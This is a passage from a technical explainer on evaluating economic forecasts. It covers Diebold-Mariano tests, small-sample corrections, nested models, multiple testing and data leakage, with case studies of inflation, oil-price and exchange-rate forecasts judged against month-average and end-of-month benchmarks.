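Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is their autocovariance at a lag of j months, which is positive if the months when one forecast does better tend to cluster.

Suppose that over 120 months of three-month forecasts, the average difference is 0.20, the variance is 1.0, and the autocovariances are 0.6 at one month and 0.3 at two. A researcher who ignores the overlap gets a standard error of √(1.0/120) = 0.091 and a statistic of 0.20/0.091 = 2.19, which looks significant at the 5% level. Accounting for the overlap gives a long-run variance of 1.0 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 2.8, a standard error of 0.153 and a statistic of 1.31. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

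The 120 overlapping months carry as much information as 120/2.8, or about 43, independent ones. If forecast 2 kept up the same advantage, the statistic would reach 1.96 after 269 months, or more than 22 years.

### Why a gap of a third may not be significant

Agyekum and Obese compare each machine-learning method with the Phillips curve at each horizon, using real-time data. Only one of the twelve tests, for gradient boosting at six months, has a p-value below 10% (0.097, with a statistic of −1.67). Gradient boosting's average squared error was 1.14 lower than the Phillips curve's at that horizon, with a standard error of about 0.68. At twelve months the difference was larger, at 2.05, but its standard error was 1.67 and the statistic was −1.22.

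Such large standard errors usually mean that a few months dominate the comparison. Suppose two forecasts score the same in every month except one, when their squared errors differ by x. The average difference is x/n and the standard error is almost exactly the same, so the statistic is about 1, however large x is. The same holds for a run of up to h bad months, because they count as one event in the long-run variance. A forecaster who wins only because of one year-long episode will therefore get a statistic of about 1 on a twelve-month test.

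The US results show signs of this. The researchers' rolling error measure, plotted for four models at the three-month horizon, jumps for all of them in 2021, when inflation took off. They also test each model's real-time errors against its revised-data errors. At twelve months, four of the eight test statistics are between 0.98 and 1.01 in absolute value. A large p-value here mostly reflects how few independent episodes the sample contains, and does not show that the forecasts are equally good.

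### Small samples and a statistic of 394,000

Even with the overlap counted, the test rejects too often in small samples, because sample autocovariances tend to be too low. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which both inflation studies use. They multiply the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compare it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. In the example with 120 months and h = 3, the factor is 0.979, so 1.31 becomes 1.28. With 45 months and h = 12, it is 0.744, which cuts the statistic by a quarter.

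Those last numbers come from Agyekum (2026), *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, a study of Canadian inflation. Its data cover only 172 months, from January 2012 to April 2026, and the forecasts start in September 2020, which leaves 57 forecasts at the one-, three- and six-month horizons and 45 at twelve months. The study does not include a no-change benchmark. Its traditional models are an ARIMA and a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts inflation and unemployment jointly. The challengers are a random forest, XGBoost (a version of gradient boosting) and two recurrent neural networks, LSTM and GRU. The table gives the RMSFE and, in brackets, the Diebold-Mariano statistic against ARIMA, where a positive number favours the challenger.

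| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 3.32 |
| VAR | 0.57 | 1.28 | 2.15 | 4.06 |
| Random forest | 1.12 (−3.43) | 1.30 (1.94) | 1.32 (2.40) | 1.07 (3.59) |
| XGBoost | 0.92 (−2.08) | 1.16 (2.69) | 1.29 (2.53) | 0.94 (undefined) |
| LSTM | 0.96 (−2.58) | 1.52 (−1.61) | 2.65 (−1.43) | 3.03 (0.54) |
| GRU | 0.65 (−2.61) | 1.51 (−1.70) | 3.05 (−1.42) | 3.34 (−0.15) |

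ARIMA is significantly better than all four challengers at one month, and the tree methods are significantly better at six. The three-month test statistics contradict the RMSFEs. XGBoost has a larger RMSFE than ARIMA, so its average squared error is larger and the statistic must be negative, but the reported value is 2.69 in XGBoost's favour. The random forest has the same problem. Either the RMSFEs and the test statistics cover different months or one set contains an error.

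ARIMA is also a weak benchmark at twelve months. Inflation averaged 2.29% over the whole sample, with a standard deviation of 1.61 points, so a constant forecast of 2%, the Bank of Canada's target, would have had an RMSFE of at most 3.19 over any 45 months of the sample. ARIMA's RMSFE was 3.32, which means part of the tree methods' lead comes from ARIMA doing worse than a constant forecast.

Agyekum attributes the undefined statistic to a difference series with almost no variance. The US study reports a similarly odd statistic, about 394,000 for support vector regression at twelve months, and explains it the same way. This explanation is doubtful. If two forecasts' errors were nearly identical every month, the average difference would also be tiny, so the ratio wouldn't have to be huge. For the variance to be almost zero in the Canadian case, ARIMA's squared errors would have had to exceed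 XGBoost's by the same ten points or so every month.

A more likely cause is a negative estimate of the long-run variance. Sample autocovariances over all possible lags add up to −γ₀/2, because deviations from an average sum to zero, so including many of them can push the estimate to zero or below. A negative estimate has no real square root, and a program that replaces it with a tiny positive number will return an enormous statistic.

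Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often the variance estimate is negative. For forecasts six months ahead, it was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. It was rarely negative with 64 forecasts, but this may not hold at twelve months, a horizon they didn't simulate, because the test then adds up eleven autocovariances instead of five. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which means automatically declaring a significant difference and makes false alarms common. Harvey and colleagues compared several remedies and found that a method by Coroneo and Iacone worked best.

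### Fixed smoothing

In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) accept that a small sample can't give a precise estimate of the long-run variance, and they raise the critical values in two ways to allow for this.

One version gives autocovariances declining weights, 1 − j/M at lag j, which keeps the variance from going negative. The 5% critical value then depends on b = M/n:

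critical value = 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

In the 120-month example with M = 10, if autocovariances beyond two months are zero, the variance is 1.0 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 2.56 and the statistic is 1.37. With b = 10/120, the critical value is 2.21 instead of 1.96.

The other version splits the differences into cycles of different lengths and estimates the long-run variance from the m longest. For 120 months and m = 4, these last 120, 60, 40 and 30 months. The statistic follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so the critical value for m = 4 is 2.31.

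Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2019), in *A Real-time Density Forecast Evaluation of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters*, simulated two equally good forecasters whose score differences were strongly correlated over time. A 5% test should find a difference in 5% of samples. These are the actual rates:

| Method | 60 observations | 30 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Original variance and normal critical values | 12.4% | 21.0% |
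| Declining weights, M = √n | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Slow cycles, m = 3 | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Slow cycles, m = 2 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

However, this also lowers the chance of detecting a real difference, and the loss grows as m falls. With m = 2, the critical value is 2.78.

Coroneo and Iacone compared forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (1987 to 2016) and the European Central Bank's survey (2006 to 2016) with those of a random walk. In both cases, the correction removed part of the professionals' apparent advantage.

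### The same test with other scores

The difference d(t) can come from any score, not only squared errors, but changing the score changes the null hypothesis. It can also change which forecaster looks better. In the first section's ten months of invented data, Forecaster A had the smaller errors but B had the better success ratio. The forecasts are for one month ahead, so the periods they cover do not overlap.

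| Score | Average difference (A minus B) | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −5.4 | −3.62 |
| Absolute error | −1.2 | −3.67 |
| Wrong sign = 1, right sign = 0 | 0.4 | 2.45 |

The 5% critical value is 2.26, so A is significantly better on both error measures and B is significantly better on signs. These results don't conflict, because they answer different questions. (The sign result is shakier than it looks. B alone was right in four months and A alone in none. Two equally good forecasters would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight, and ten months are too few for the t distribution to be a good guide.)

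With zero-one losses, the average loss difference is the gap between two success ratios. The Diebold-Mariano test can therefore compare a forecaster with "always up", which the Pesaran-Timmermann test can't do. In the ten-year record of stock returns, the forecaster and "always up" had the same success ratio, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is zero, although the Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is 1.30.

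For densities, Amisano and Giacomini applied the test to log scores in 2007. An average difference of 0.20 means that the better forecast gave the outcomes 22% more density, since exp(0.20) = 1.22. The test also works with the CRPS, but the two scores can rank two forecasts in opposite orders. In the previous section, a forecast with half the true standard deviation was worse than one with double the true value by 0.49 a month on the log score, but better by 0.046 on the CRPS. With enough months, both differences would be significant.

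Coroneo and colleagues applied the test to density forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, using the ranked probability score and a multi-category Brier score. They had only 62 observations. One year ahead, the professional forecasters beat simple benchmarks on unemployment and economic growth but struggled to beat them on inflation. Inflation stayed close to the central bank's target up to 2008, which left the forecasters little room to improve on the benchmarks.

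### Forecasts, models or methods

Economists disagree about what the test compares. Diebold argued in a 2015 retrospective that it compares forecasts, regardless of how they were produced. The researcher has two series of forecast errors, perhaps from surveys, and tests whether their expected losses are equal.

West, and later Clark and McCracken, ask whether the models would be equally accurate if the researcher knew the best values of their parameters. Real forecasts use estimated parameters, so the standard error may need to reflect this extra noise. Coroneo and Iacone explain that the noise can sometimes be ignored, for example when the estimation sample is much larger than the evaluation sample. It can also be ignored when the researcher uses the same loss for estimation and evaluation, such as fitting a regression by least squares and scoring it by squared errors.

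Giacomini and White (2006) instead compare whole forecasting methods, including their estimation windows and estimation error, so a regression fitted to 60 months of data and the same regression fitted to 240 count as different methods. Their theory requires that estimation error persist as the number of forecasts grows, which holds for a rolling window of fixed length. Strictly, it doesn't cover the expanding windows used in the two inflation studies.

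The choice between West's question and Giacomini and White's matters in the stock-return example because the correct answers differ. The model with a non-zero mean was correct, so it is the better one under West's question. But with the mean estimated from five years of data, its expected errors were slightly larger than those of no-change, so no-change is better under Giacomini and White's.

### Nested models

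A model is nested in a larger one if setting some of the larger model's parameters to fixed values gives the smaller model. For example, the no-change model for returns is the larger model with its mean set to zero. The Phillips curve is likewise nested in the nine-predictor regression for US inflation.

If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model still estimates coefficients for them, which adds noise to its forecasts. With three useless predictors and 60 months of data, its expected squared error is about 3/60, or 5%, higher. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, point out that the smaller model should therefore be expected to have the lower squared error when the two are equally good in West's sense. The two forecasts also become identical as the estimation sample grows, so the average difference and its standard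 error both shrink to zero. Their ratio may not follow a normal distribution, and Clark and McCracken worked out special critical values for it.

Clark and West's simpler remedy removes the noise from the larger model's score. With ŷ₁ as the small model's forecast and ŷ₂ as the large one's, the monthly difference becomes

f(t) = e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

and the researcher tests whether its average is above zero. Normal critical values then give slightly fewer false alarms than intended.

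The expression for f(t) simplifies to 2e₁(e₁ − e₂). This is twice the quantity used in a test of "forecast encompassing", which checks whether mixing some of forecast 2 into forecast 1 would reduce the errors. The adjusted test likewise checks whether the larger model contains useful information, even if that model's own forecasts are worse.

Suppose the small model forecasts inflation of 2.0%, the large one forecasts 2.4%, and the outcome is 2.1%. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, so the small model was clearly better. Yet f(t) is 0.01 − (0.09 − 0.16) = +0.08, which counts in favour of the large model because inflation was above 2.0%, as that model predicted. This may suit a researcher who wants to know whether a predictor matters, but it doesn't suit someone who has to pick one of the two forecasts.

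In a *Comment* on Diebold's retrospective, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) also object that compensating large models for their complexity gives up much of the protection that tests on new data provide. They value these tests mainly because estimation error puts large models at a disadvantage, which makes it hard to find a winner just by trying many models.

Diebold asked why anyone would compare models on held-back data, since holding it back wastes it. Hansen and Timmermann agree that this isn't a powerful test of whether a coefficient is zero, but they defend it for judging how well a method would have forecast with the data available at the time. In practice it isn't always clear whether two models are nested or overlap. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, modify the Diebold-Mariano statistic with a random perturbation so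 that researchers don't have to test for this first.

### When the better forecast changes

An average over the whole evaluation sample can hide a change in which forecast is better. Suppose that in the 120-month example forecast 2 was better by 0.70 a month in the first five years and worse by 0.30 a month in the last five. The average difference is still 0.20 and the statistic is still 1.31, so the difference is not statistically significant.

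Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010) computes the statistic over a moving window, using the long-run variance from the full sample. For the first 60 months, this is 0.70 / √(2.8/60) = 3.24. The researcher compares the largest value across all windows with a critical value that is higher than usual, because many windows give many chances of a large value. When each window is half as long as the sample, the critical value is about 2.78 at the 5% level. The first window exceeds this, so by this test forecast 2 was better for a time. A user today would care more about the last window, where forecast 1 leads with a statistic of −1.39, too close to zero to rule out luck.

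Neither inflation study runs this test, though both find that the most accurate model changes over time. In the US data, the three-month errors of the random forest and the no-change forecast cross repeatedly. In Canada, the random forest's one-month RMSFE was 1.48 during the inflation surge of 2021 to mid-2023 and 0.49 afterwards, while ARIMA's was 0.58 and then 0.36. Most of the forest's poor record comes from the surge, partly because a forest forecasts by averaging inflation rates from its training data and so can't predict a rate above the highest one there.

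### Many models tried at once

Agyekum and Obese's single p-value of 0.097 comes from a set of twelve tests. If no method were better or worse than the Phillips curve and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.10 would be 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which here gives more than 1, so the result is no evidence against luck. The correction is too strict when the tests are closely related, as these are, but a less strict one wouldn't make the result convincing, because the p-value was marginal before any correction.

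White's "reality check" (2000), which Hansen refined in 2005, accounts for how the models' results are related. The researcher shifts every model's average advantage over the benchmark to zero, then resamples blocks of months many times and records the largest advantage any model gets in each resample. The best model's actual advantage has to exceed most of these recorded values.

A published table may show far fewer models than researchers tried. Hansen and Timmermann simulated a search in which every predictor was useless. They tried all models with a given number of predictors and kept the best. When they judged models on the data used to fit them, choosing from 25 candidate predictors produced a "significant" winner more than 70% of the time. On new data, a search among four-predictor models had to cover 20 candidate predictors, which gives 4,845 models, before the false-alarm rate reached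 5%. Evaluating forecasts on new data therefore gives considerable protection, as long as the test makes no adjustment in favor of large models. However, trying several dates for splitting the data between estimation and evaluation, and reporting the best result, can more than quadruple the rate of false alarms.

### What real-time data changed

Revisions differ greatly between series. In the US study, figures for payroll employment changed 12.9 times on average after their first release. Consumer price figures changed five times, but the standard deviation of the total revision to inflation was only 0.10 points. Models that rely on past inflation and unemployment were therefore about as accurate with real-time data as with revised data. The nine-predictor regression lost the most accuracy with real-time data. Its RMSFE at twelve months was 2.17 with real-time data and 1.78 with revised data,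 so testing on revised data would have understated its real-time RMSFE by 18%. Even for this difference, the Diebold-Mariano statistic was only 1.00. Gradient boosting was slightly more accurate with real-time data at six and twelve months.

Agyekum and Obese measured how far each predictor moved the random forest's three-month forecasts on average. With revised data, the most important predictor was inflation in the PCE index, the Federal Reserve's preferred price measure, which moved the forecast by 0.78 points. With real-time data, that fell to 0.04 points, and the forest relied on current consumer price inflation instead. The RMSFE hardly changed between the two datasets. They conclude that the forest relied on PCE inflation largely because the revised data included information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast.

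There is reason to doubt this. The reported revisions to PCE inflation had a standard deviation of 3.2 points and reached 11.1 points, which is too large for ordinary corrections when PCE inflation itself peaked at only about 7% in 2022. A change of base year could explain them. Statisticians periodically reset the index to 100 in a later year, which lowers all its values. If that lowers them by 6%, and someone divides this year's price level on the new base by last year's on the old one, true inflation of 2% comes out as −4%. The direction of the revisions also fits, because a later base year lowers price indices but raises output measured in that year's dollars, and PCE inflation was revised up on average while output growth was revised down. If this happened, the forest correctly ignored a damaged series, and a real forecaster, who would take both price levels from the same vintage, would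 have had a better series. The real-time penalty for the nine-predictor regression may be partly an artefact for the same reason.

The outcome data are also revised, so forecasts can be scored against different vintages. The US study scores both sets of forecasts against revised inflation. Coroneo and colleagues score theirs against the first, fifth and latest releases. The choice of release matters more for other series. For example, the first figure for euro-area growth in the third quarter of 2002 was 0.83%, and the latest is 1.24%. Revisions also affect the test itself, because the usual theory assumes that the data don't change after publication. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, derive versions of the test that allow for revisions.

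### Leaks that no test can repair

These tests check whether chance could explain the difference in average scores, and they take the score differences as given. If one forecaster used information from after the forecast was supposed to be made, the average difference is biased. Adding months then makes the false lead look more certain, because the standard error shrinks while the bias remains.

Revised data are one such leak, and the training data for a multi-month forecast can be another. To learn to forecast twelve months ahead, a model might pair data from March 2021 with inflation in March 2022. That pair was unavailable before April 2022. If a program trains on every pair that starts before the forecast origin, it includes outcomes from up to eleven months after that origin.

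Forecast errors that hardly grow with the horizon are a warning sign that a model was trained on data from after the forecast origin. In the Canadian study, XGBoost's RMSFE fell from 1.29 at six months to 0.94 at twelve, while ARIMA's rose from 1.78 to 3.32. In the US study, gradient boosting's RMSFE rose by only 4% between three and six months with real-time data, while every other model's rose by at least 27%. These patterns don't prove a mistake, because both papers describe their training as limited to data available at the forecast origin, and the Canadian twelve-month scores cover fewer months. But the case for machine learning depends on these results, so it would be worth checking the code before relying on them.

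Pretrained forecasters bring a newer version of the problem. Developers train them on huge collections of time series, and users apply them to a new series without fitting anything. If the collection includes US inflation for 2022, a forecast for 2022 is based partly on the values it is supposed to predict. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers split their data inconsistently, which risks such leaks. The benchmark therefore comes with a training collection of about 230 billion data points that doesn't overlap with the test data.

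Removing the test series from the training data may not be enough for inflation. Prices surged in many countries at about the same time, so training on British or German inflation for 2022 gives a model a good deal of information about the American figures. The safe method is to score a pretrained model only on months after its training data end. For a model with data up to the end of 2025, that leaves less than a year of outcomes so far, and in the example above a real advantage took 269 months to show.

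## Oil prices and exchange rates as monthly averages: choosing the benchmark

A monthly oil price is usually the average of about 21 daily prices, so a "no change" forecast can mean two things. The month-average forecast predicts that future monthly averages will equal last month's average. The end-of-month forecast predicts that they will equal the price on last month's final trading day. Most studies of the real oil price (the price adjusted for inflation) used the month-average forecast as their benchmark, and many found forecasts that beat it.

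### The models that beat last month's average

Baumeister and Kilian (2011), in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, rebuilt the data that forecasters had in each month from 1991 to 2010. They used these data to forecast the price of West Texas Intermediate, the main US crude, and the average cost of imported crude to US refiners, which they treated as a stand-in for the world price. Their main model was a VAR that forecasts the oil price jointly with world oil production, oil inventories and a measure of global economic activity based on shipping rates.

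For the refiners' cost one month ahead, a version using 12 months of past data had a mean squared error 25% lower than the no-change forecast's, and so an RMSFE 13% lower. A version using 24 months predicted the direction correctly 61% of the time one month ahead and 65% three months ahead. For West Texas Intermediate one month ahead, the 24-month version's mean squared error was 14% lower than the no-change forecast's. These results looked remarkable because forecasters of stock prices and exchange rates rarely beat the no-change forecast. However, much of the 24-month version's advantage for the refiners' cost came from 2008 to 2010, when oil prices swung sharply.

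In *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World*, Baumeister and Kilian then combined forecasts from six models, with weights that were either equal or based on each model's past errors. They reported directional accuracy of up to 77% and reductions in mean squared error of up to 18%. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) broadly reproduced the main findings in *Real-time Forecast Combinations for the Oil Price*.

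### The last closing price as the benchmark

At the end of a month, a forecaster knows both the month's average price and the last day's closing price. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2020) uses the closing price as the benchmark and tests the usual models against it on real-time data from 1992 to 2018. The table gives mean squared errors for West Texas Intermediate, each divided by that of the month-average forecast.

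| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-month price | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| VAR using monthly averages | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Combination using monthly averages | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| VAR using closing prices | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Combination using closing prices | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
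| Futures using closing prices | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

At one month, using the end-of-month price as the forecast cuts the mean squared error by 39% relative to using the monthly average. No model fitted to monthly averages comes close to that reduction. The models do much better when fitted to end-of-month prices, but most of the improvement comes from the price itself. The combination's mean squared error is 0.58 times that of the monthly average, only 5% below the end-of-month price's ratio of 0.61.

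Benmoussa and colleagues found that the models' leads over the closing price were rarely statistically significant. Only the futures-based forecast was clearly better, and only at 12 and 24 months, where its mean squared error was 12% and 19% lower. It needs no estimation:

forecast = current real price × (1 + log futures price − log current price − expected inflation)

If oil costs $80, a futures contract for delivery in a year costs $76 and expected inflation is 2%, the forecast real price is about $74.

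Baumeister and Kilian had advised against the method that survived, after finding that a version of it did not significantly reduce mean squared error at horizons up to twelve months. The extra decade of data changed the result. Alquist and Kilian also found that, before 2010, futures did not forecast nominal oil prices better than the last closing price did. The result may therefore depend on the period, and 27 years contain only 27 separate twelve-month spans.

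Even against the month-average benchmark, the VAR lost part of its advantage in later data. For the refiners' cost, the same kind of twelve-month VAR beat the month-average forecast by 25% in data to mid-2010, but by only 8% in Benmoussa and colleagues' data to 2018. For West Texas Intermediate, they found that the models often did best around the 2008 financial crisis and got worse afterwards, while the closing price's advantage at short horizons was stable throughout.

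Ellwanger and Snudden (2023) found that, one month ahead, every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average did worse than the end-of-month price. Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, replicated Baumeister and Kilian's original exercise with the end-of-month benchmark and found no consistently significant improvement from the models at short horizons. Futures again did better, but only at longer horizons. By September 2026, a Federal Reserve note on futures-based forecasts described the current price as the standard benchmark.

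### Why the average is out of date

To calculate the size of the closing price's advantage, suppose the daily price is a random walk, each day's shock has variance 1, and a month has n trading days.

Next month's average differs from the latest closing price only because of next month's shocks. The first day's shock moves all n daily prices, the second moves n − 1 of them, and the last moves only one. Their effects on the average are therefore n/n, (n − 1)/n and so on, down to 1/n. Squaring these and adding them up gives the error variance of the end-of-month forecast:

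(1² + 2² + … + n²) / n² = (n + 1)(2n + 1) / (6n) = 7.51 when n = 21

The month-average forecast misses the same shocks, but it also underweights news that has already arrived. A shock on the last day of the month is in only one of the 21 prices that make up the average, although it has moved the current price in full. The gap between the closing price and the month's average has a variance of

(1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²) / n² = (n − 1)(2n − 1) / (6n) = 6.51

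These shocks are independent of next month's, so the variances add up. The error variance of the month-average forecast is

(2n² + 1) / (3n) = 14.02

The RMSFE of the end-of-month forecast relative to the month-average forecast is √(7.51 / 14.02) = 0.73, a 27% reduction even though the series is unpredictable.

Each further month adds 21 to both variances, because neither forecast contains any of the later shocks. The difference between the variances stays at 6.51 while both grow, so their ratio moves towards one.

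| Horizon | Error variance, end-of-month | Error variance, month-average | Relative RMSFE | Success ratio of the end-of-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.51 | 14.02 | 0.73 | 74% |
| 3 months | 49.51 | 56.02 | 0.94 | 61% |
| 6 months | 112.51 | 119.02 | 0.97 | 58% |
| 12 months | 238.51 | 245.02 | 0.99 | 55% |

Real oil prices behave much like a random walk. A random walk implies mean squared error ratios of 0.54, 0.88 and 0.97 at one, three and twelve months, and Benmoussa and colleagues found 0.61, 0.89 and 0.96. For Brent crude, the one-month ratio was 0.57, which is even closer to the random walk value.

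### A 74% success ratio without any foresight

The last column of the table is calculated from the same variances. Under the month-average benchmark, a sign forecast is correct if the next average moves in the predicted direction from the last average. The end-of-month forecast predicts a rise whenever the closing price is above the month's average. The predicted change has a variance of 6.51. The realised change is the predicted change plus next month's shocks, and has a variance of 14.02. The correlation ρ between them is therefore √(6.51 / 14.02) = 0.68.

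If the shocks are normal, the chance that two such changes have the same sign is

success ratio = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 74% for ρ = 0.68. At three months ρ² is 6.51 / 56.02, which gives 61%, and at twelve months it is 6.51 / 245.02, which gives 55%. In the oil data, the end-of-month price had success ratios of 71%, 60% and 59% at these horizons.

The forecaster gets these scores because part of the outcome is already known. In early November 2026, for example, it was easy to predict that Brent's average for the month would be lower than October's. It was harder to predict whether that average would be above or below the price at the time.

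McCarthy (2023), in *Essays in Empirical Macroeconomics and Finance*, proves that the meaning of a success ratio depends on whether researchers measure direction from the last average or the last daily price. Suppose the daily series is a random walk with symmetric shocks. Measured from the last average, the end-of-month forecast has an expected success ratio above 50%. Measured from the last daily price, every forecast based on past information has an expected success ratio of exactly 50%, because the price is equally likely to rise or fall from there, whatever happened before. In McCarthy's simulations, the end-of-month forecast had a success ratio of 70% on weekly averages, 74% on monthly averages and 75% on quarterly averages.

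The Pesaran-Timmermann test can't correct for this. It adjusts for how often the series rises, but here the predicted and realised signs really are related. With a success ratio of 74%, the statistic would on average reach the one-sided 5% threshold after about twelve months. McCarthy simulated monthly averages of a random walk and applied the later version of the test, which allows for streaks. A forecast built from daily data appeared to have directional skill one month ahead in 100% of samples when changes were measured from the last monthly average, but in only about 5%, the rate expected by chance, when they were measured from the last daily price.

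The wrong benchmark can also make forecasting skill harder to detect. When McCarthy made the daily series predictable, the test detected this predictability somewhat less often with the month-average benchmark than with the end-of-month one.

### Repeating last month's direction

A forecaster who sees only monthly averages can't use the closing price, but averaging still makes the series partly predictable, because one jump in the price can raise the average two months in a row. If a price is 100 until the middle of March, then jumps to 110 and stays there, the average is 100 in February, about 105 in March and 110 in April.

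Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain*, worked out the size of this effect. As Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, restates the result, when each period's figure averages m values of a random walk, the correlation between one change and the next is

(m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

If a series follows a random walk, the correlation between consecutive changes in its monthly averages depends on m, the number of values in each average. The correlation is 1/6 for two values, 0.249 for 21 trading days, and approaches 1/4 as m grows. Changes more than one month apart are uncorrelated.

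The arcsine formula then gives the success ratio for a forecaster who simply predicts that the average will move in the same direction as last month:

1/2 + arcsin(0.249) / π = 58%

Over the 324 months of the oil study, a success ratio of 58% would give an average Pesaran-Timmermann statistic of about 2.9, well above the usual threshold. The rule works only at short horizons, though. Its success ratio is 54% for the change over three months and 52% over twelve.

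The rule is much less useful for point forecasts. Forecasting that last month's change will repeat in full, not just in direction, gives an RMSFE 23% above that of the month-average forecast. The sign is right slightly more often than not, but the predicted change is usually too large. The Federal Reserve note includes a momentum forecast of this kind, using percentage changes, among its benchmarks. On averaged data, such a forecast can appear to predict direction skilfully even when its errors are large in the same test.

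The best forecast from averages alone predicts a smaller move. It takes last month's average and adds a fraction θ of the previous forecast's error:

forecast = last average + θ × (last average − previous forecast of it)

This is the forecast from the IMA(1,1) model, an integrated moving average, which is exactly the process produced by averaging a random walk. With 21 trading days in the month, θ is 0.27. The forecast's mean squared error is 6.7% below that of the month-average forecast, and its success ratio is just over 58%, so repeating last month's direction is close to the best possible sign forecast using only past averages.

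In Benmoussa and colleagues' data, four models that used only past average prices had one-month-ahead mean squared errors 5% to 8% lower than those of the month-average forecast. Averaging alone would produce about the same reduction if daily prices were unpredictable. Snudden, in *Predictability of Aggregated Time Series*, calls such averaged series "predictable by construction".

Averaging doesn't fully explain Baumeister and Kilian's original 25% reduction. A forecaster with only past averages of a random walk couldn't have achieved one that large, so the rest must have come from the other variables, the way refiners' costs behave, or luck. The 8% that remained in the longer sample is close to what averaging alone would give. The combinations' 77% is harder to judge without knowing the horizon. One month ahead, it is near the 74% available from the closing price, but at twelve months averaging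 would explain only 55%.

### Exchange rates in 83 countries

Oil is only one series, and its history is volatile. McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, ran the comparison on four kinds of exchange rate in 83 countries. A bilateral rate is the value of a currency in US dollars, and an effective rate is its trade-weighted value against a basket of trading partners' currencies. Each can be nominal or real, with the real rate adjusted for differences in consumer prices.

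Economists often need forecasts of average exchange rates because exports, company revenues and inflation build up over a month or quarter. McCarthy and Snudden found 19 papers that forecast average effective rates and 18 that forecast average bilateral rates. All of them used the average no-change benchmark and fitted their models to averages. The problem was confined to forecasts of averages, since the many papers that forecast the rate on a particular day used the latest daily rate as their benchmark.

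Researchers who studied real effective exchange rates had little choice of benchmark, because nobody published the rates daily. McCarthy and Snudden built a daily series for each country by multiplying each day's nominal rates by that month's relative price levels, then combining them across trading partners using trade weights from the International Monetary Fund. They also allowed for publication delays, so each forecast used only the prices and weights known at the time. The forecasts run from January 2004 to September 2022, and every model used at least ten years of data.

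The next table compares the two no-change forecasts. It gives the median country's relative RMSFE and success ratio for the end-of-month forecast, both measured against the month average.

| Exchange rate | Relative RMSFE, 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Success ratio, 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated random walk | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 74% | 61% | 55% |
| Nominal bilateral | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 71% | 61% | 53% |
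| Real bilateral | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 69% | 59% | 52% |
| Nominal effective | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 72% | 62% | 54% |
| Real effective | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 69% | 58% | 52% |

(The paper's text puts the simulated one-month gain at 17%, but its own table and the derivation above both give 27%.)

Nominal bilateral exchange rates behave almost exactly like a random walk. One month ahead, the end-of-month forecast had significantly smaller squared errors than the monthly-average forecast in 96% of countries, and significant directional accuracy in all countries. Twelve months ahead, these shares were 14% and 23%.

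Real bilateral rates gain less. One likely reason is that forecasters don't yet know the latest inflation figures, which adds a similar error to both forecasts. For effective rates, the end-of-month forecast gets the direction right nearly as often as it would for a random walk, but its errors are only 3% or 4% smaller than those of the month-average forecast. McCarthy and Snudden take this as evidence that effective rates don't follow random walks.

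### Which predictability remains

McCarthy and Snudden then tested simple models against both benchmarks. The model in the next table predicts each day's rate from the previous day's, forecasts every day of the coming month, and averages those forecasts. The figures are the shares of countries in which the model was significantly better one month ahead, at the 5% level.

| Exchange rate | Squared error, against month average | Squared error, against end-of-month | Direction, against month average | Direction, against end-of-month |
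|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal bilateral | 74% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| Real bilateral | 81% | 31% | 87% | 10% |
| Nominal effective | 54% | 37% | 97% | 33% |
| Real effective | 65% | 56% | 99% | 28% |

Forecasts of nominal bilateral exchange rates look successful in three-quarters of countries if the benchmark is last month's average. With a different benchmark, the same forecasts for the same months are significantly better in only 3% of countries. This is no evidence of predictability, because a two-sided test at the 5% level would find a significantly better model in about 2.5% of countries by chance alone.

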